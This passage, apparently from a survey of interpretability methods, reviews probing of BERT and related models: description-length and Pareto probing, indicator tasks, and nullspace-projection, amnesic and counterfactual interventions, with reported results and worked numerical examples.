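Unlike usable information, minimum description length (MDL) accounts for how many examples a probe needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe saves bits because labels to which it assigns high probability get short codes. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it.

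The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then train again on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

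$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Take an invented case with 800 labels and 17 tags. Without a probe, each label costs 4.09 bits and the whole set costs 3,270. Two representations, A and B, need the following:

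| Block | Probe's training labels | A, bits per label | A, total | B, bits per label | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | none | 4.09 | 409 | 4.09 | 409 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 0.6 | 240 |
| All 800 | | | 999 | | 1,349 |

The final loss is the same for A and B, so a study that trained one probe on 400 labels would find no difference between them. The code for B is 350 bits longer because a probe needs more examples to learn the property from B. The property is equally decodable from both but more extractable from A.

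The other method, the variational code, sends the probe explicitly. It is a Bayesian version of probing, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L_\theta].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the average number needed to send the labels, where $L_\theta$ is the number for weights $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$. A weight that can be imprecise without harm takes few bits to send, and the training method that Voita and Titov used also removes unnecessary units. Researchers previously had to shrink the probe or its training set by hand to expose the weakness of random baselines. The variational code accounts for the size of the probe, and the online code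 accounts for the amount of training data.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and a large probe with two hidden layers. Encoding the 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
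| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take almost twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings and found that the probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of them, though the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. On layer 1, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels, which serve as the control task. Codes for the control task also get longer from layer to layer, which is more evidence that a control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

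Code length also separates trained networks from random ones, though less sharply. On the edge-probing version of the part-of-speech task, a probe on layer 1 of ELMo reached 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192 kilobits. When the weights above the embeddings were random, accuracy was 95.7% and the code was 294 kilobits.

The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers depends on the measure. These are the results for parts of speech, with selectivity worked out from the accuracies above:

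| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 97.3% | 1 |
| Selectivity | 5.6 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Online code | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Usable information beyond the input embeddings | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

The accuracy ranking is unreliable, because it reversed when Voita and Titov changed the random seed from 1 to 0, while the ranking by code length stayed the same for all five seeds. The last row comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used a linear probe and different text. With their method, they answered the question Hewitt and Liang had left open about these layers. Layer 1 is still ahead, by 0.20 to 0.16, once word identity no longer counts, but its lead is half what simple subtraction gave. Selectivity is the exception. It favors layer 2 because it subtracts the control task, and it still does so when measured in bits instead of accuracy.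 The random labels took 419 kilobits more to encode than the real ones on layer 1 and 602 more on layer 2.

Voita and Titov stress that their two codes agree, and for most tasks they do. For named entities and for relations such as cause and effect, however, the variational code is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2, while the online code is shorter on layer 2. The differences are small, at 3 kilobits or less.

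MDL results still depend on the researcher's choices. The variational code's length depends on the prior, and the online code's length depends on the training procedure and the size of the dataset. If the invented example continued to 80,000 labels at 0.6 bits each, B's code would still be only 350 bits longer than A's, but the difference would be 0.7% of the total instead of 35%. Code lengths are therefore comparable only for the same set of labels. Voita and Titov's results are all for ELMo, though Fayyaz and colleagues later applied MDL to BERT's layers.

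### Accuracy against complexity

MDL combines a probe's complexity and its errors into one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately in *Pareto Probing*. They argue that pursuing only accuracy or only simplicity leads to absurd results. Researchers who want only accuracy end up building the best possible tagger, while those who want only simplicity should prefer one-hot vectors to BERT, because word identity is the best single clue to a word's part of speech and one-hot vectors encode nothing else.

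Pareto probing trains many probes on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, is the representation's overall score. Suppose that complexity runs from 0 to 1 and that one representation's frontier has two probes, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.70 and one with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.90. The area is $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.64$. If a second representation's frontier has a probe with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.60 and another with complexity 0.8 and accuracy 0.95, its area is $0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.61$. The second representation therefore ranks lower despite its higher maximum accuracy.

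Everything then depends on how one measures complexity, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues tried several ways. For linear probes they used the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many directions in the vector the probe can use, and its nuclear norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. For probes with up to five hidden layers, they shuffled the labels of the training data and measured how many the probe could memorise. These are the areas for parts of speech, with multilingual BERT first and fastText second:

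| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / **0.86** | **0.78** / 0.76 | **0.71** / 0.70 |
| English | **0.91** / 0.87 | **0.80** / 0.77 | **0.79** / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / **0.90** | **0.80** / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | **0.80** / 0.78 | **0.74** / 0.70 | 0.50 / **0.57** |
| Turkish | 0.84 / **0.88** | 0.75 / **0.76** | 0.67 / **0.69** |

In Basque, Finnish and Marathi, which representation scores better depends on how complexity is defined, even with the same task and vectors. The ranking of contextual models can change too. In English, multilingual BERT scores 0.91 to RoBERTa's 0.87 with the nuclear norm, but 0.80 to RoBERTa's 0.81 with rank. Some of these gaps are small enough that another set of probes might reverse them, but in Finnish a 0.04 lead for fastText becomes a 0.02 lead for BERT.

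Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy a task. On their English data, assigning each word its most frequent tag is already 86% accurate. They propose full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to choose each word's parent from all the words in the sentence. When complexity is measured by memorised labels, BERT's area for parsing is 0.57 in English and fastText's is 0.40. BERT also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). Results on a harder task still depend on the complexity measure, but the gaps between representations are less likely to depend on which measure is used.

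They also use this framework to criticise MDL. A prior over probes in effect defines which probes are simple, and for linear probes a particular prior yields a nuclear norm penalty. A researcher can always choose a prior that favours some probes over others. The Bayesian version makes the preference explicit, which helps readers, but the preference is just as arbitrary.

### Tests without a trained probe

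Some researchers prefer to avoid trained classifiers. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) uses the term "indicator tasks" for tests that read a property directly from the vectors, usually from how similar they are. Perturbed masking and the attention tests belong to this group. The paper compares indicators with linear probes on vectors from which an algorithm had tried to erase a property, since a good measure should no longer detect that property.

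Their first case was gender bias in BERT-base. They labelled words as masculine or feminine by how close their vectors were to those of explicitly gendered words, so that "engineer" might count as masculine and "lipstick" as feminine. The erasure method removed the directions that let a linear classifier separate the two groups.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 99.95% | 48.7% |
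| Association with career and family words (effect size) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and its neighbours' bias | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The probe no longer detects the bias, but the other two measures have hardly changed. Words with the same bias are still near each other, even though no flat boundary separates the groups. Both findings can be true because the probe and the neighbour test test for different arrangements of the vectors. In terms of usable information, the two tests belong to different predictive families.

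The second case concerned grammatical features such as tense and number. Levy and colleagues compared two ways of erasing several features from BERT and similar models. One changes the vectors after each feature, and the other computes all the changes before applying any. Their test uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", and records which word's vector is least similar to the rest. In this set, "strolling" is the odd one out in form and "bumped" in meaning.

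| English | Before | Changed after each feature | Changed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's average F1 on grammatical features | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 |
| Picks the odd one out in form | 9.4% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| Picks the odd one out in meaning | 77.5% | 41.1% | 88.7% |

Changing the vectors after each feature works better according to the probe, which recovers less grammar afterwards. The other method works better according to the indicator, and the results for Spanish and Hebrew show the same reversal. The clearest evidence is that the first method badly damages meaning. It is less clear that this method leaves more grammar behind. The test picks one of four words, so when meaning gets weaker, the other three must come up more often, and 20.2% is still below the 25% expected from random picking. The probe also used each word's vector in its sentence, while the indicator used an average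 over all of the word's occurrences.

Levy and colleagues recommend reporting indicators alongside probes. They acknowledge that an indicator score of 87% is as hard to interpret as the same score from a probe, and that indicators may miss linear separation, which probes are good at finding. Indicators need no training, but they still make assumptions about how a model stores a property, since a test based on similarity can only find properties that make vectors similar.

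## Removing or changing information to see whether BERT uses it

Accuracy, selectivity and description length measure what information an outside classifier can extract from a vector. To find out whether the model itself needs that information, researchers have to create a situation where the information is useless, remove it, or replace it with something false.

### A property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a grammatical property was useless, and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, because a feature that is the same in every sentence can't help to tell the three answers apart.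 They call this a control dataset, and they built two more, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

The control datasets contained between 43,178 and 102,452 of the 392,702 training pairs in the original collection. For a fair comparison, Ravichander and colleagues also trained each network on a sample of the same size in which the property varied. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its states into one sentence vector:

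| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing gives 50%. Across all four networks they tested, the two versions never differed by more than 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the recurrent network started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full collection, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and varying tense in training again made almost no difference.

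An artificial task that used no English gave the same result. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less information about the "c", so training may not remove useless information when a network has room to store it.

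Ravichander and colleagues relied on an automatic parser to build their control datasets, and their rule for tense agreed with the standard probing labels in only 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. The networks they studied were also much simpler than BERT. A control dataset for BERT itself would be hard to build, because BERT is trained to predict words, and almost any grammatical property could help with that. Researchers who study BERT alter its vectors instead.

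### Iterative nullspace projection

A common way to take information out is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to remove gender bias. For a property with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Subtract from every representation $h$ its component in the direction of $w$:

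$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

After step 2, the first probe's weighted sum is zero for every vector, so the probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. The nullspace is the set of vectors for which that sum is zero. If a property has more than two labels, each probe has one weight vector per label, and the method removes the directions of all these weight vectors at once.

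For example, if the vectors have two coordinates and the probe for grammatical number has learned $w = (1, 0)$, removing the component along $w$ turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). If the second coordinate contains no information about number, one round is enough to remove the number information.

But suppose the second coordinate is 1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones, and most of the plural nouns in the data are animate. Three plural nouns are at (2, 1) and one is at (2, −1), while three singular nouns are at (−2, −1) and one is at (−2, 1). The first round again removes the first coordinate. A new probe can still classify six of the eight nouns correctly by guessing "plural" for animate nouns and "singular" for inanimate ones, so INLP removes the second coordinate too. Every vector is then (0, 0), which means INLP has removed animacy as well as number.

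The guarantee also applies only to linear probes. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from static word embeddings over 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer of BERT-base, passed the changed vectors to the output layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. They did this once with the word visible in the input, which is how most probing studies run BERT, and once with the word masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained.

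Any change to the vectors could hurt the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If INLP does no more harm than that, they see no evidence that BERT uses the property. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of visible words and 57% to 58% of masked words correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards:

| Property | Probe accuracy (visible) | Visible, random removal | Visible, INLP | Masked, random removal | Masked, INLP |
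|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

There is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. When INLP removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words fell by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random removal. Most of the damage was to function words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

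Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but hardly used, at least by the output layer. A probe finds them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions of visible words. When words were masked, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier in the network. Removing them at layers 5 to 7 did cause the largest losses on masked words, although the loss for phrase starts was small there too.

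Removing dependency-label information lowered accuracy on visible words by 87 points, but this figure is misleading because removing random directions lowered it by 82. Only 5 points are therefore specific to dependencies, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information. With masked words, the two kinds of removal had the same effect, because INLP had left nothing in the vectors. INLP had removed 820 directions by the paper's count, which multiplies rounds by labels, while the vectors have only 768 components.

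The paper's best-known claim is that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. The rank correlation between them was about 0.09 in absolute value ($p = 0.87$). But this counts the whole drop in accuracy as importance, including the part that random removal also causes. Counting only the drop beyond the random control gives a correlation of about 0.58 on the same figures for visible words. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be significant, so neither result is strong evidence. The phrase-boundary results do show that BERT can make little or no use of a property that a probe predicts accurately, but not that probe accuracy and use are generally unrelated.

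As another control for collateral damage, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label of the removed property to each changed vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, they concluded that losing that property was enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but for dependency labels it reached only 73.8% on visible words and 20.5% on masked ones. This control is rather generous, because it supplies the true part of speech of a word that BERT would normally have to predict. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy on masked words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%.

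### Removing a property from earlier layers

The results of the same experiment on earlier layers partly conflict with the pipeline claim. With visible words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most harm at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with random removal. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had placed parts of speech near the bottom of BERT. With masked words, the removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could predict the tags well only near the top.

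These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the pipeline studies measured where a property becomes readable, while removal measures whether the rest of the network can work without it from that layer on. BERT's later layers can also rebuild the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed the tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after removal from a higher layer. A late peak may therefore partly reflect how few layers are left to rebuild the information. Elazar and colleagues also used BERT-base, while the pipeline study used BERT-large.

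### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Two years earlier, in *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had reached a much more favourable conclusion about probes. To study subject-verb agreement, they trained probes to predict from a recurrent language model's internal states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the upper layer's memory cell, the probes were right 91% of the time on average in sentences where the model went on to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, but only 65% of the time in the other sentences.

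Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to correct the model. They paused the model after it had read the subject and compared the probe's prediction of the subject's grammatical number with the correct answer. They then adjusted the model's internal states slightly to reduce the probe's error and let the model read on. Its accuracy on verb agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed. They concluded that probes can detect features that the model actually uses.

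The ordinary sentences are weak evidence, since there were only 41 and the improvement was three sentences. The improvement on the nonsense sentences, 18 out of 369, is more convincing. The result means that the later steps of the model respond to the direction the probe found. It doesn't mean that the model had this information and failed to use it, because the intervention supplied the right answer.

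Giulianelli and colleagues pushed a property toward a particular value, which shows whether a direction can affect the output, while Elazar and colleagues deleted a property, which shows whether the model needs it. If a model stores grammatical number in two separate forms, pushing one copy may well change the verb, but deleting that copy may change nothing because the other is still there. INLP repeatedly removes information until a linear probe can't find any more copies, but it can miss copies in other forms.

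The tasks also differ. Choosing between "suggests" and "suggest" depends almost entirely on number, while predicting an arbitrary word depends on many things, and the position of a phrase boundary may rarely be decisive. Even so, removal did more harm than the random control for four of the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, at least when the words were visible. Both results could therefore be true, since Giulianelli and colleagues had tested only one property.

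### Number agreement in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied removal to BERT but chose a task that requires the removed property, grammatical number. BERT had to prefer "goes" to "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT was already known to do this well, so it must use number in some form, and the researchers wanted to find that form. They removed number from BERT-base with INLP, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement and on the later layers.

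They report strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, one that a linear probe can find and INLP can remove. For number, then, what Giulianelli and colleagues found in a recurrent network also seems true of BERT.

A probe for grammatical number can find information that BERT doesn't use. The interventions indicated that BERT uses separate subspaces for the number of nouns and of verbs, even though a single linear probe trained on both could extract practically all the information about number, which suggests a shared encoding. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding spurious if a probe can detect it but the model doesn't rely on it.

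They also found that information about number moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through the vectors of other words rather than directly. Probing every layer would not have revealed this, because the extractable information about number was near its maximum throughout for both nouns and verbs.

### Making BERT misread a clause

Removing information about a property can show that BERT relies on it, but not that BERT uses it as English grammar requires. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this by putting false information into BERT's vectors. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so the verb has to agree with "skater". If BERT uses information about clause boundaries as grammar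 requires, changing its vector for the blank to indicate that the blank is inside the clause should make BERT more likely to choose a verb that agrees with "officers".

Their method, AlterRep, starts with INLP, which finds eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits a vector $h$ into the part that INLP would keep, $h^N$, and its components along the directions $w$. AlterRep gives all those components the same sign and multiplies them by a constant $\alpha$. If each $w$ has length 1 and points toward "inside", then

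$$h^{\text{inside}} = h^N + \alpha\sum_w |w^\top h|\,w, \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h^N - \alpha\sum_w |w^\top h|\,w.$$

Suppose there is one direction, $w = (1, 0)$, and a word outside a relative clause has the vector (−2, 1). INLP would change the vector to (0, 1). With $\alpha = 4$, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used, AlterRep would change it to (8, 1) to represent "inside" or (−8, 1) to represent "outside". Both vectors are farther from zero along $w$ than the original, which may make them unnatural, but other values of $\alpha$ gave similar trends.

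To find the directions, they used sentences with all verbs in the past tense, so that the directions would not pick up information about agreement. They then changed the vector at the gap in one layer at a time and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". In BERT-base, the average probability of the wrong verb was 8% before the change. The false "inside" signal raised it by up to 14 points, at layer 7. The correct "outside" signal lowered it by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences that BERT had got wrong before the change, the same signal lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

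As expected, the effect disappeared in sentences without relative clauses. It also disappeared when both nouns had the same number, since BERT should then choose the same verb either way. Random directions produced no such pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent these clauses partly as one category.

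Altering the vectors gave the expected results only at layers 5 to 8, although probes could tell with high accuracy at every layer whether a word was inside a relative clause. In BERT-large, the corresponding layers were 12 to 17. Someone relying on probes alone could therefore have picked almost any layer as the place where BERT represents relative clauses. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the layers without an effect, because later layers are non-linear and could transform an altered vector in ways their method does not account for.

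### Choosing between two correct readings

Changing a representation to mark a word as inside a clause when it is outside makes the representation wrong. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, avoided this problem by using ambiguous sentences, where both structures are legitimate. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank can be "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, or "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

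They trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probes on a version of BERT-large, along with deeper, non-linear versions of the distance probe. For each sentence, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted BERT's vectors step by step until the probe's output matched one of the two trees as closely as possible. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the adjusted vectors.

Adjusting the vectors toward the "were" tree made plural verbs more likely. With a three-layer distance probe, the increase was significant at layers including 6 to 14. A second set of sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the blank fits a word like "she" under one tree and an adverb like "suddenly" under the other, and BERT's predictions shifted toward the words that fit the tree used for the adjustment.

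Two of their comparisons show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that changing the vectors will consistently affect the model's output. The probes for word depth scored well, but changing vectors to suit them had no consistent effect on BERT's predictions of the missing word. In a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, every probe scored well, but no change to the tree had a consistent effect on the answers. When asked who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", this model did not reliably follow the tree that the researchers had imposed. Tucker and colleagues say this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fine-tuned model doesn't use the syntax that the probes detect.

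The non-linear distance probes produced stronger effects than the linear one, so Tucker and colleagues question the advice to prefer simple probes. But a more flexible probe also has more ways to change a vector. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which a more powerful intervention may change the target property more completely but also do more damage to everything else. It is then hard to know whether the intended change or the damage altered the model's behaviour.

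### When the probe points in the wrong direction

All these methods depend on a probe to locate the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can choose the wrong direction even under ideal conditions, where the right direction would give 100% accuracy. This can happen when another feature correlates with the property among the examples closest to the boundary between the classes.

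The first coordinate again stands for number and the second for animacy. Two plural nouns are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two singular nouns are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate separates plural from singular perfectly. But training a linear classifier of the kind Elazar and colleagues used finds the boundary farthest from the nearest example. That distance is 1 with the direction (1, 0) and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, with (1, 1), so training selects the slanted direction even though it is no more accurate.

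INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), and the four vectors become (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). A model that used only the second coordinate, to tell animate from inanimate nouns, now fails on two of the four. In an amnesic study, this drop would be interpreted as evidence that the model used number. A second round removes (1, −1), which reduces all four vectors to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues say this affects amnesic probing, among other methods. In their experiments on tasks such as natural language inference and opinion classification, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation got stronger. Eventually the classifier could only guess, even if it had never used the property.

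Removing random directions doesn't control for the accidental loss of related information, because random directions are not correlated with anything useful. Adding the correct labels afterwards is a better test, and it showed that removing information about dependency labels had also removed other information. Parts of speech remain difficult, since knowing that a missing word is a conjunction leaves only a handful of candidates. When BERT can no longer predict "and", it may have lost the part of speech, much of the word's identity, or both. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may rely on features that merely correlate with the labels, and they ask readers to treat causal interpretations with caution.

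The study of relative clauses is less vulnerable to the concern that changing BERT's representations damages other information. Such damage might well cause agreement errors, but there is no obvious reason why it would cause them only when the two nouns differ in number, or why changing the representations in the opposite direction would reduce them.

### Removing less

One remedy is to remove a single direction instead of training probes repeatedly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) computes this direction by subtracting the average vector of one group from that of the other. In the example above, the plural nouns average (2, 0) and the singular nouns (−2, 0), so the method removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves animacy intact. When applied to gender in word embeddings, this single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well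 as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

*LEACE* (2023) turned the idea of minimal removal into a formula that requires no trained probe. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, the changed vector is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}\,(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ describes how the components vary together. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, $P$ picks out the directions that still vary with the property, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. Among all methods that shift and linearly transform the vectors, this one blocks linear prediction with the smallest average squared change. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction. By their own count, Elazar and colleagues had removed between 22 and 52 for each phrase boundary.

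A variant of the formula uses each word's correct label to remove the property. In effect, it subtracts the part of the vector that is predictable from the label alone and keeps the remainder.

Smaller removals should make amnesic experiments easier to interpret, since shrinking the vectors would cause less of the damage. But they can't separate properties that go together in the data. In the earlier example with eight nouns, the averages are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), so the direction between them includes some animacy. A property removed from the data as a whole can also still be readable within a subgroup. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender may be impossible to predict across all professions but still predictable among nurses.

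None of these methods removes information that is encoded non-linearly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a removal method that follows the gradients of a non-linear classifier, which is also meant to avoid the loss of dimensions that INLP causes. The paper studies fairness rather than grammar. The trade-off between removing information thoroughly and damaging other information applies here too.

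### How reliable the interventions are

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the main families of methods. It measured completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention transforms the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it affects other properties (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). No method was reliable at all layers. Non-linear interventions were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than those that change its value.

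This ranking favours the evidence from relative clauses and ambiguous sentences over the evidence from amnesic probing. It may explain why Tucker and colleagues got stronger effects from non-linear probes in BERT's middle layers. Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable methods affect a model's behaviour more, so a weak effect may mean that the intervention was poor rather than that the model ignores the property.

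Researchers can also intervene without a probe, as Kumon and Yanaka did with NPIs. They copied activations from real sentences instead of using a classifier's weights. This avoids the slanted directions that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it works only if the paired sentences differ in little besides the property of interest.

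## Probe scores compared with the model's behaviour

Unlike interventions, behavioural tests don't change BERT's vectors. They compare the probabilities that BERT gives to a right word and a wrong one, as the cloze test of NPIs does. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* calls such tests "direct probes" of the language model, but they use no trained classifier, so a good score can't come from a classifier learning the task on its own.

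If BERT reliably gives "thanks" a higher probability than "thank" after "the editor of the papers", its prediction must depend on information that distinguishes the subject from the nearest noun. This behavioural test doesn't show which layer holds the information or in what form, but probes and interventions can help find out. A low score on the test is harder to interpret, because BERT may lack the information or may have it but not use it to predict the word.

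### Agreement in real and meaningless sentences

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected BERT to do badly at subject-verb agreement because it gets word order only from the position vectors in its input, whereas recurrent networks process words in order. He took sentences from three earlier studies, masked the verb, and compared BERT's scores for the verb's singular and plural forms.

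One set of test sentences comes from Wikipedia and contains "attractors", nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "papers" in "the editor of the papers". Another replaces the content words of real sentences with random words of the same part of speech and inflection, so that the model can't rely on meaning. The third consists of constructed sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad".

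| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | Recurrent network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 97% | 97% | – | – |
| Wikipedia, four attractors | 97% | 96% | – | – |
| Meaningless | 83% | 80% | 74% | – |
| Constructed, verb after a prepositional phrase | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Constructed, verb after an object relative clause | 89% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Constructed, verb inside a reported statement | 83% | 86% | 99% | 93% |

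The last two columns come from the earlier studies and are only roughly comparable with BERT's scores, since BERT also saw the words after the gap and was trained on more text. Goldberg left "is" and "are" out of the Wikipedia and meaningless sentences because the words after them can reveal the answer ("is a teacher", "are teachers"). He suspects that the recurrent network's 99% reflects overfitting to one construction.

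BERT-base still scored only 84% on the 311 meaningless pairs without an attractor, so the drop from 97% probably comes from the odd word combinations and not from interfering nouns. Goldberg concludes that BERT has made real syntactic generalisations. This seems fair for agreement, because memorised sentences and plausible meanings wouldn't help much with the meaningless set.

*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to 26 languages and four kinds of agreement, and BERT filled 94.3% of the gaps correctly. According to *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020), accuracy in the 2019 study fell when the agreeing words were farther apart or there were more distracting nouns, although these factors had made almost no difference in Goldberg's Wikipedia sentences.

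### Negation, roles and damaged sentences

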